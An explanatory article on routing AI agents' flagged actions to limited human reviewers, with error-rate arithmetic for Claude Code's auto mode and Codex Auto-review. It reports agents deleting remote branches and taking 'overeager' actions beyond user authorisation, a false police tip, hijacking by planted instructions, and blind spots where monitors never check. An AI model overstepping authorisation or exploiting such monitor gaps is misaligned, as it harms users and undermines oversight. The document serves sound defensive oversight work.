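# How to route flagged AI agent actions to human reviewers when reviews are limited

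## What an escalation ladder does and why human review is scarce

An escalation ladder is a series of reviewers, each more expensive than the last, with rules for passing a case upward. In a court system, for example, trial judges hear most disputes, appeal courts hear a fraction of those, and a supreme court hears very few. Companies that run AI agents need something similar because automated checks can flag far more actions than people have time to review.

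Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through one of its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Between the planning and the action, ordinary software called the harness turns the model's output into a real command. An escalation ladder attaches to the harness because the harness can hold a command until a reviewer approves it.

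### From a command to a person

A user once asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Local branches are stored on the programmer's machine, and remote branches are stored on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites this case from Anthropic's incident log as an example of what the company's newer system should stop.

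In that system, a monitor reads the command before it runs. A monitor is an automated check, in this case an AI model, that flags an agent's action when it judges that the action may be harmful. It flags the deletion because the request was vague, nobody can undo the deletion, and the user may have meant only local branches.

Each level of review is a rung on the ladder. When the monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. The user hears about it only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. A larger organisation might add rungs between the monitor and the top, such as a slower and more careful model, then an engineer on duty, then a security team. The human rungs have a review budget, which is the number of cases or minutes of work that the reviewers can handle in a given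 period.

The branch case also shows why the top rung is worth having. Whether the deletion was harmful depends on what the user meant. That isn't clear from the text of the command, but the user could clarify it in seconds.

### Two errors and two defaults

Suppose the user did want the remote branches gone. Stopping the deletion is then a wrongful block, a harmless action that was stopped. If the user meant only the local ones and the deletion runs, that is a wrongful pass, a harmful action that got through. Two rates describe how often a monitor misjudges. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it misses. (Recall, a term common in this literature, is one minus the false negative rate.)

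Whether a false positive becomes a wrongful block depends on what happens to a flagged action before anyone reviews it. Block-by-default stops the action unless a reviewer releases it, while allow-by-default lets it go ahead unless a reviewer stops or reverses it.

Whether flagged actions are blocked or allowed by default determines which mistakes a human reviewer can fix. If they are blocked, the reviewer can undo a wrongful block by releasing the action, but might also release a harmful action that the monitor rightly caught. If they are allowed, the reviewer can prevent or undo a harmful action only by reaching it before it runs or while someone can still restore what it changed. Harmless flagged actions then only take up the reviewer's time. Under either default, reviewing flagged actions doesn't fix the monitor's misses, because a harmful action that isn't flagged never enters the review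 queue.

How much this matters depends on how much harm each error does. Anthropic says a wrongful block usually leads to a single retry, after which the agent tends to find another path. This makes block-by-default attractive for coding work. It would be less attractive for an agent that handles urgent payments, where a stopped action may have no substitute. Allow-by-default is easiest to defend where people can reverse what the agent did. Of 998,481 agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still 800 in every 100,000. An AI model made those classifications, and half the traffic was software engineering, so the figure may not carry over to other fields.

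### Three routes to a person

In the simplest arrangement, a human reviewer sees only the actions that the monitor flags. Depending on whether flagged actions are blocked or allowed by default, the reviewer can find actions that were wrongly blocked or are about to be wrongly allowed, but can't find harmful actions that the monitor failed to flag.

An affected party can also appeal, asking a higher reviewer to reconsider a decision. Appeals expose wrongful blocks well, because the user whose task has stalled knows about the block and usually knows why the action was harmless. They expose wrongful passes much less reliably, because the user may be content with the result and the person harmed may be a stranger who doesn't know an agent was involved. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports an example, in which a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide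 to the Philadelphia police in July 2026.

The remaining route is an audit, in which the overseer picks cases to check whether or not anyone has complained. An audit can reveal either error, and only an audit can catch a harmful action that no monitor flagged and no victim noticed. Some actions never reach a monitor. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer with restricted permissions, and its automatic reviewer examines only the actions that cross the sandbox's boundary.

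*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments, illustrates what auditing unflagged cases adds. When the simulated AI caught fewer errors, reviewing only the cases it had flagged brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25. However, the combined scheme was more vulnerable to reviewers failing to fix errors that the AI had correctly flagged, because flagged cases got no ordinary review afterwards. An overseer who audits only unflagged actions would have the same gap.

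Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had broken into outside systems during testing. It had a model review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, and found four incidents.

### Why people cannot approve everything

The obvious alternative to a ladder is to ask a person every time an action needs approval. Coding agents started out roughly that way, but the number of requests made it impractical. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automatic reviewer allowed 713 of the 720 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals the agent found a safer path, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked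 the user. At the same ratio, 100,000 actions a day would produce 7,200 approval requests under manual approval, which would take 60 hours to answer at half a minute each.

People who are asked to approve many actions tend to do so without checking them carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day and approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. But when Anthropic swapped a plainly dangerous command into the prompts of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates this problem by making a reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depend on how many cases came earlier in the queue. On that assumption,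 escalating more flags can make reviewers more likely to miss a dangerous action, even when they get through every case.

Half a minute is not always enough. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that large organisations were short of review capacity before agents began proposing changes, and that at such a scale neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. A reviewer cannot tell from the command alone whether anyone still needs a remote branch, and has to find out elsewhere.

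Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Since August 2026, automated checking has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of the company's paid plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An escalation ladder formalises roughly this division between automated and human review.

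### The arithmetic of rare harm

A hypothetical company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 50 are harmful. Its monitor has a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17%, and its staff can review 100 cases a day. The example assumes the error rates that Anthropic published for Claude Code's monitor. The other three numbers are round assumptions chosen to make the problem easy to see.

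The monitor catches 83% of the 50 harmful actions, or 41.5 on an average day, and misses 8.5. It also flags 0.4% of the 99,950 harmless actions, which comes to about 400. The company therefore has about 441 flags a day and can review fewer than a quarter of them. Only 9.4% of the flags point to real harm. As a formula, with the base rate (the share of all actions that are harmful) written as b:

share of flags that are harmful = b × recall ÷ [b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate]

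= 0.0005 × 0.83 ÷ [0.0005 × 0.83 + 0.9995 × 0.004] ≈ 0.094

A monitor that wrongly flags only one harmless action in 250 is accurate, but most of its flags are still false alarms. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 2,000 to 1, so even if the monitor catches almost every harmful action, it raises about eight false alarms for each one it catches. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignoring how rare the event is.

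The base rate is also the input a real company would know least about. The table shows what happens if it is ten times higher or lower, with the monitor unchanged.

| Harmful actions a day | True flags | False flags | Misses | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 415 | 398 | 85 | 51% |
| 50 | 41.5 | 400 | 8.5 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 4.15 | 400 | 0.85 | 1.0% |

When there are 500 harmful actions a day, half the flags are real, so reviewing almost any of them is a good use of a reviewer's time. When there are only 5, a reviewer who checks 100 flags at random sees about one harmful action a day. If harmful actions then increase tenfold, from 5 to 50 a day, the total number of flags rises only from 404 to 441. A company that watches only its flag count could miss a serious increase in harm.

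For the same reason, a monitor's precision on a test set (the share of its flags that are correct) is a poor guide to what reviewers will see. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that test sets contain harmful cases at far higher rates than any real deployment.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that when break-ins are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving ten records, with one security officer to answer the alarms. Even with perfect detection, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that only about two thirds of alarms were genuine. At 1 in 1,000, which Axelsson equated with 100 false alarms a day, the genuine share would fall to about 2%,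 and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. Changing the detection rate made much less difference.

The same holds for the company above. Raising the monitor's recall from 83% to 100% would increase the harmful share of flags from 9.4% to 11.1%, while halving the false positive rate would increase it to 17.2%. Perfect recall would still be valuable because it would eliminate the 8.5 daily misses, but it would barely improve the review queue.

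One response is to tune the monitor until its flags fit the review capacity. The benchmark paper says operators do this in practice, choosing a false positive rate based on how much they can review rather than on a precision target. To cut daily flags to 100 with recall unchanged, the company would need a false positive rate of about 0.06%, roughly a seventh of the assumed rate. A stricter threshold on the same monitor would normally lower recall as well as false positives. Some monitors cannot reach a false positive rate that low at any setting.

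If the monitor stays as it is, the value of 100 reviews a day depends on whether unreviewed flagged actions are blocked or allowed by default. If reviewers never err and pick flags at random, then under block-by-default they release about 91 harmless actions a day, while about 309 other harmless actions stay blocked and the 8.5 harmful actions the monitor misses go through. Under allow-by-default, they stop 9.4 harmful actions a day, but about 41 go through, made up of 32 that were flagged but not reviewed and the 8.5 misses. Spending the whole budget on random audits of unflagged actions would find harmful actions much more slowly. About one in 11,700 unflagged actions is a miss, so 100 audits a day would find one about every four months.

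## How automated monitors sort actions before a person is asked

The error rates in the worked example, 0.4% and 17%, come from a monitor that checks actions in stages. Many of an agent's actions run without any model reading them, a quick check clears most of the others, and a slower check examines the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described such a system for their coding agents and published figures on its accuracy.

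### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a monitor approves or refuses the agent's actions in place of the user. In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, some actions never reach the monitor. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, are on a fixed allowlist and run immediately. Commands that match a rule the user has written in advance also run immediately, although auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can inspect those edits later through version control.

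Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project. A model first filters these actions quickly, giving a one-word verdict of block or allow, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Allowed actions run. If the verdict is block, the same model reads the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. This second stage receives only the actions the filter blocked, so it can correct the filter's false alarms but not its misses.

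Anthropic tested the filter alone and then the two stages together on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, real "overeager" actions (the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised), and synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

| Test set | Measure | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
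| 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Based on these figures, the reasoning stage clears about 95% of the false flags it receives on the real actions, reducing them from about 850 to 40. On the overeager actions, the filter catches 93.4% and the two stages together catch 83%, so the reasoning stage wrongly clears about 11% of the true flags it receives (10.4 ÷ 93.4). On the synthetic leaks, it wrongly clears about 4%.

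The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from 9 misses in 52 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The example assumed 8.5 misses a day for the company with 50 harmful actions a day, but with this interval the company could miss anywhere from 5 to 15. The 11% loss is even less certain, since it amounts to five or six actions.

Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. If such actions are also harder for a monitor to recognise, the real miss rate is higher than 17%.

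In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but inferred too much from something the user had said. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a proposed set of changes to shared code). The monitor treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions, but the drawbacks of each version outweighed the benefits.

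Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on this weakness. They wrote 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose scope or risk was not, and examined the 253 actions in which the agent changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the harmful actions, partly because 93 of the 253 were edits inside the project, which the monitor never checked. Among the 160 actions it checked, it still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and flagged 31.9% of the harmless ones.

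Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to the different workload, which seems right. Their result shows that a monitor's error rate varies with the kind of work, but it doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, because their requests were deliberately ambiguous. An organisation whose staff give agents vague instructions about shared systems should expect an error rate above 17%.

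Anthropic has changed the system since March. According to its current documentation, *permission modes*, the monitor now runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. Edits to some sensitive files inside the project are not automatically allowed, unlike other edits there. A user's consent counts only if they name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

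The newer accuracy figures look better, but they measure different things. In August Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the plainly dangerous commands in its study of 1,053 testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The monitor's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Neither result came with a new false positive rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the monitor better distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones and how much from it blocking more actions overall.

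In March, Anthropic judged auto mode to be a substantial improvement on running an agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. It called the system "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It repeated that warning in August, and it writes in the current documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

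### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox than on a monitor. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, the agent has no network access and can typically change files only in the current workspace. It must submit a request to do anything beyond those limits, such as connecting to the network or changing a file elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes sending approval requests that previously went to the user to a second Codex agent. This agent has the narrower job of deciding whether a single requested action should run, and it gives a reason for its decision. Auto-review changes only who reviews the request, and doesn't enlarge the sandbox or grant new permissions.

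Fixed rules can settle some requests before the automated reviewer reads them. OpenAI (2026) says that when it runs Codex internally, it lets common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and blocks specific dangerous commands or requires approval for them. It also allows some network destinations, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found four layers of permission checks in the July version of Codex, two of which had moved towards Claude Code's design. It also found that Codex's automated reviewer blocks an action if it runs out of time or returns an unreadable answer. Claude Code likewise blocks an action when its monitor returns no verdict, so in both products these failures can block harmless actions but don't let harmful ones through.

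In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the sandbox reduced the number needing a decision to 720. The automated reviewer, together with the agent's ability to find another approach after a refusal, reduced the number that interrupted a person to 3.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from March 2026, all of which users had approved. This measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. If all the requests were harmless, the remaining 0.9% would be the false positive rate at the boundary. But people readily approve prompts, so some of those refusals may have been correct, which would make the true rate lower. OpenAI gives no false positive rate of its own.

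To test safety, OpenAI used cases it had at least partly constructed, because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic attacks in which planted text tried to make the agent run hostile code or send out data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI says the reviewer let those cases through mostly because they were not serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. The reviewer scored 96.1% on a further benchmark, but that benchmark counts a success if the reviewer refuses any action in a run, which is easier than catching a particular harmful step.

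The rates of 90.3% for Auto-review and 83% for auto mode don't show that Auto-review is better. Auto mode's 83% comes from real actions, and it caught 94.3% of synthetic cases. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of cases behind its percentages, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for them.

The one direct comparison has a different problem, which is that its results reflect the agents more than their monitors. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to make 720 attempts to hijack each company's agents through planted instructions. With Auto-review on, 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access to the machine. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but even without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%.

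Codex has changed as well. Anthropic noted in August that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review after the test. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) describes a 5 August update that changed how models with strong cybersecurity skills interact with the approval system. OpenAI's documentation still points readers to the April results, which OpenAI obtained with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer.

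OpenAI says that Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee". Its testers found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving a command. OpenAI also warns that an agent hiding its intentions might submit a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

### What an extra rung can change

Auto mode's reasoning stage lowered the false positive rate and also lowered recall. Any rung that can only clear flags does this, however good it is, because it can remove actions from the flagged pile but never add one. The two effects follow from simple multiplication:

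recall of both rungs = recall of the first × share of true flags that the second keeps

false positive rate of both rungs = false positive rate of the first × share of false flags that the second keeps

For auto mode, recall is 0.934 × 0.889 ≈ 0.83 and the false-positive rate is 0.085 × 0.047 ≈ 0.004. The second factor in each product is the share of actions flagged by the fast filter that the next check also flags. That share can't exceed 1, so the second check can't raise recall. Anthropic therefore tuned the fast filter to block too much, because the second check can clear a harmless action that the filter flags but can't catch a harmful one that it lets through.

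The loss can still be worth accepting. With the filter alone, the company with 100,000 actions a day would face about 8,540 flags, of which about 0.5% would be harmful. The reasoning stage reduces this to 441 flags, of which 9.4% are harmful. About 5 more harmful actions get through each day, but some 8,100 harmless ones go ahead without human review. The harmful share rises because the stage keeps 89% of true flags but under 5% of false ones. A stage that kept both in equal proportion would shorten the queue without raising the harmful share, which the company could do just as well by discarding flags at random.

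A rung that can only add flags, by contrast, checks the actions the first monitor passed, and it raises both recall and the false positive rate. Suppose the company's second monitor catches half of the first monitor's 8.5 daily misses and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless actions it checks. Recall rises from 83% to 91.5%, but the false positive rate almost doubles, to 0.8%. The second monitor adds about 4 true flags and 398 false ones a day, so only about 1% of its flags are worth a reviewer's time.

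A person who reviews nothing but flags is a clearing rung too, and so can't lift the ladder's recall above the monitor's 83%.

Letting some actions through unchecked at the start of the ladder limits recall in the same way. The recall of the whole system is the monitor's recall multiplied by the fraction of harmful actions that reach it. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the monitor caught 29.7% of the harmful actions it checked, but the whole system caught only 19.0%, which implies that about 64% of harmful actions reached the monitor. Auto-review's 90.3% applies only to requests at the sandbox boundary, so it should also be reduced, by an amount that depends on how much damage an agent can do inside the sandbox.

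### When two monitors make the same mistakes

The second monitor in the example caught half of what the first one missed. That was an assumption, and a generous one if the two monitors tend to fail on the same cases. If each misses a share m of harmful actions, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 if they fail independently, 1 if they always fail together), then:

share of harmful actions that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

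If each monitor misses 17% of harmful actions (m = 17%), two independent monitors would both miss 2.9% of them, while two that always fail together would still miss 17%. The table applies this to the company's 50 harmful and 99,950 harmless actions a day. Each monitor has a false positive rate of 0.4%, and the correlation is the same for false flags as for misses.

| Correlation | Flag if either monitor objects: misses | False flags | Flag only if both object: misses | False flags |
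|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 798 | 15.6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 599 | 12.0 | 201 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 400 | 8.5 | 400 |

At a correlation of 1, the second monitor changes nothing under either rule. At 0.5 it still helps, but far less than one would expect from multiplying the two error rates. A designer who expects three monitors with 17% miss rates to all miss only 0.5% of harmful actions is assuming that their errors are independent.

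Monitors that read the same material are probably not independent. A programmer who types "make clean" tells the computer to follow a clean-up recipe stored in the project. That recipe might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The command is identical in both, so a monitor that reads only the command cannot tell them apart, and neither can a second monitor reading the same command.

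In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and the same innocent-looking command, but in one of them the command ran a tool that secretly destroyed a file. Monitors that judged from text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither. One of them, TS-Guard, blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of the harmless ones. Auto mode blocked few of either, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm under it.

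Showing a monitor what a command changes worked better than having it judge more strictly. When Wu and colleagues gave a capable model the whole conversation, only 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the matching harmless tasks. It blocked the same share when asked to predict what the command would do. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the same model what had changed. Harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked only 1.0% of the harmless ones.

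These results call for some caution because Wu and colleagues designed both the winning system and the test, which contains only hidden harm. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its monitor instead of Anthropic's, and their overall failure rates don't show how often any two systems failed on the same task. But the twins isolate the cause. For hidden harm, a second monitor is useful if it has evidence that the first one lacked, while a different model reading the same text may add very little.

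The same applies to auto mode's two stages, which receive identical material. The reasoning stage can clear an ordinary command that the filter wrongly flagged, and the fall from 8.5% to 0.4% suggests that it often does. But it can't detect anything that was missing from that material.

People and monitors can miss the same dangerous actions too. In Anthropic's tester study, people stopped 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5%). If their mistakes had been independent of the monitor's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

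## Which flags a person should see when reviews are capped

The company in the worked example gets about 441 flags a day and can review 100. It can make the monitor raise fewer flags, or it can choose which of the 441 to review. Raising fewer is simple if the monitor scores every action, because the company can then set a higher threshold for flagging.

### Setting the threshold from the budget

Suppose the monitor rates how suspicious each action is from 1 to 10 and flags everything above a threshold. To keep false alarms within the number people can review, the company runs the monitor on a large sample of harmless actions and picks a score that only a small enough share of them exceed. If people can review 100 false alarms per 100,000 actions, that share is 0.1%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recommends setting thresholds this way, using only harmless traffic. Research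 on AI control, which studies how to safely use AI systems that may be untrustworthy, also assumes when measuring safety that people can check only a small fixed share of traffic (2% in the study that the benchmark paper describes).

The company has to decide whether 100 is a limit on false alarms or on all flags. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats the two as equivalent in practice, because nearly all flags are false. But the two limits differ when the limit is very low and the monitor is good. If the company's monitor could still catch 83% of harmful actions at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise 41.5 true flags on top of the 100 false ones, and the reviewers would fall behind.

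A limit on all flags is easier to apply than a limit on false alarms. The company takes recent traffic of every kind and sets the threshold so that 0.1% of actions score above it. To limit false alarms, it needs a sample that someone has checked for harmful actions. Ten thousand unchecked actions would include about five harmful ones, and a good monitor would score those among the top ten. The company would then set the threshold too high, because the top ten scores determine it.

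Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. It caps one kind of error, here the false positives that fill the queue, and then makes the other as rare as possible. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that the best rule under such a cap flags the cases whose evidence is much more likely if the action is harmful than if it is harmless. A monitor's score works equally well if it ranks actions in the same order.

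Limiting the number of missed dangerous actions, instead of the number of reviews, would leave the reviewers' workload uncontrolled. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports a test of this approach with an AI monitor on 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The monitor could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too.

Another advantage is that the threshold doesn't depend on the base rate, which the company hardly knows. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives a numerical example in which a false positive cap of 5% puts the threshold at a score of 1.65. If the cases to be caught become twice as common as the others, the threshold stays at 1.65, whereas a rule that minimises total errors would lower it to 0.65 and wrongly flag 25.7% of the other cases. When harm is rare, that rule raises the threshold instead. A monitor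 using it flags an action only if the action is more likely harmful than not, which would be true of almost nothing in ordinary agent traffic.

Matching the cap on a sample doesn't guarantee that it will hold on future traffic. In a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), only about half of the thresholds chosen in this way kept the true false positive rate under the cap. The remedy is to set the threshold somewhat higher. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, restate the formula for how much higher. If the company sorts n harmless scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as its threshold, then for a cap of α:

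chance of exceeding the cap ≤ the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The company picks the smallest k for which this chance is acceptable, say 5%. With 10,000 harmless actions and a cap of 0.1%, matching the sample would leave 10 actions above the threshold, but the 5% guarantee allows only 4. With 100,000 harmless actions it allows 83 out of a nominal 100, so a larger sample wastes less of the budget.

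The sample also has to be large enough. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if even the highest score in the sample can't guarantee the cap, no lower score can. For the highest score, the formula reduces to (1 − α)^n. At a cap of 0.1%, this falls below 5% only when n reaches 2,995. The method assumes that future harmless actions resemble the sample, so the company would have to repeat it whenever its agents take on new kinds of work.

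If the company runs several monitors, the cap has to apply to their combined output. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, reports on seven detectors that were each set to flag 10% of clean traffic. Together they sent 47% of it to review, compared with the 52% that seven independent detectors would flag. The benchmark therefore combines the detectors' outputs into one score and sets a single threshold on it.

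### When too many actions share the top score

A threshold can separate actions only if their scores differ. If 0.2% of harmless actions score 10 out of 10, even a threshold of 10 gives the company 200 false alarms a day, and any higher threshold flags nothing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this limit the saturation floor. When a share φ of harmless cases gets the maximum score, every threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least φ.

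A monitor's lowest achievable false positive rate can be very high. The benchmark allowed a rate of 10%, a hundred times the company's cap, but two of the monitor designs had no threshold that met this limit on one of its tests. Their lowest achievable rates were 63% and 86%. In that test, the agent came across a harmful instruction in outside text, and the harmless runs were those in which it ignored the instruction. Both designs judged how harmful the conversation sounded, so they gave many of the harmless runs the highest score too. When the model from one of these designs read the same conversation but rated only the agent's latest action, it caught 99.7% of the harmful runs within the 10% limit.

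Another monitor in the same paper had one role read and summarize the material and another give the verdict. In a different test, it gave the top score to about a quarter of harmless runs. According to a follow-up check, most of these false alarms occurred because the reader's summary had primed the judge. A review process in which each stage passes its suspicions up to the next could have the same problem.

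Finer scores sometimes break ties. The benchmark averages five ratings from the same model, which gives steps of 0.2 instead of 1, and for some monitors it uses the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe". But actions rated 10 all five times are still tied at 10. The company could also review a random half of the tied actions, which would keep it within the review limit but miss about half of the true flags among them.

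Published results rarely show whether a monitor would work at a budget as small as the company's. The benchmark's two main tests contain 583 and 947 harmless runs, well short of the 2,995 needed to guarantee a cap of 0.1%. In the benchmark, choosing a threshold on the same data used for scoring also inflated monitors' scores. With one model, choosing the threshold on separate data reduced the share of harmful runs flagged at the right time by about 12 percentage points on average.

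The monitor in the worked example outputs only "block" or "allow", so the company has no threshold to raise and has to choose which flags to review on some other basis.

### What one review is worth

A review is worth the loss it prevents, minus any loss it causes and the cost of the reviewer's time. For a single flagged action, let

- p be the chance that the action is harmful
- L be the loss if a harmful action goes through
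- B be the cost of a wrongful block
- h be the chance that the reviewer recognises a harmful action
- k be the chance that the reviewer releases a harmless one
- c be the cost of the reviewer's time.

Under allow-by-default, an unreviewed flag has an expected loss of pL. A reviewer who gets to it in time prevents that loss with probability h:

value of a review under allow-by-default = pLh − c

This leaves out the further loss of (1 − p)B(1 − k) from harmless actions that the reviewer stops by mistake. Including it makes little difference unless harm is very unlikely.

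Under block-by-default, leaving the flag alone lets no harm through, but it costs B if the action was harmless. The reviewer recovers that cost by releasing a harmless action and causes a new loss by releasing a harmful one:

value of a review under block-by-default = (1 − p)Bk − pL(1 − h) − c

As p rises, a review becomes more valuable under allow-by-default and less valuable under block-by-default. If the other quantities are the same for every flag, the best review order under one default is the reverse of the best order under the other. Reviewers should start with the most suspicious flags under allow-by-default, but with the flags most likely to be false alarms under block-by-default, because blocking already prevents the most suspicious actions from doing harm.

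The table compares a careful reviewer (h = 0.95) with one who recognises harm only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did. It sets B at 1, L at 50 and k at 0.95, and leaves out the reviewer's time. The unit is the loss from one wrongful block.

| Chance of harm | Allow-by-default, h = 0.95 | Allow-by-default, h = 0.136 | Block-by-default, h = 0.95 | Block-by-default, h = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
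| 1% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 9.4% | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −3.2 |
| 30% | 14.3 | 2.0 | −0.1 | −12.3 |
| 60% | 28.5 | 4.1 | −1.1 | −25.5 |

The negative numbers mark flags that the company should leave blocked. Setting the block-by-default value to zero, with c again ignored, gives the chance of harm at which review stops paying:

break-even p = Bk ÷ [Bk + L(1 − h)]

For the careful reviewer, this is 0.95 ÷ 3.45, or about 27.5%. For the reviewer who recognises 13.6% of harm, it is 0.95 ÷ 44.15, or about 2%. The company's average flag has a 9.4% chance of being harmful. If the weaker reviewer checked 100 flags at random, they would release about 86 harmless actions and 8 harmful ones, leaving the company worse off by the equivalent of 320 wrongful blocks. Under allow-by-default, the same reviewer would still help by catching about one in seven harmful actions.

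Suppose the company finds that 140 of its 441 flags each have a 25% chance of being harmful, while the other 301 each have about a 2% chance. If reviewers are careful and unreviewed actions are allowed by default, using all 100 reviews on the riskier group is worth as much as avoiding about 1,190 wrongful blocks, compared with roughly 100 for the safer group. If unreviewed actions are blocked by default, reviewing the riskier group is worth about 9 and reviewing the safer group about 88. In both cases, reviewing the wrong group first would lose around nine tenths of the benefit.

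The ratio of L to B matters as much as the reviewer's skill. *Oversight Has a Capacity* also treats its worst missed actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and describes this as a chosen value. If L were 10, a careful reviewer under block-by-default would be worth using on any flag with less than a 66% chance of harm. If L were 500, that limit would drop to 3.7%. One ratio can't suit both a deleted test file and a deleted customer database, so the company would need at least a rough estimate of L for each type of action.

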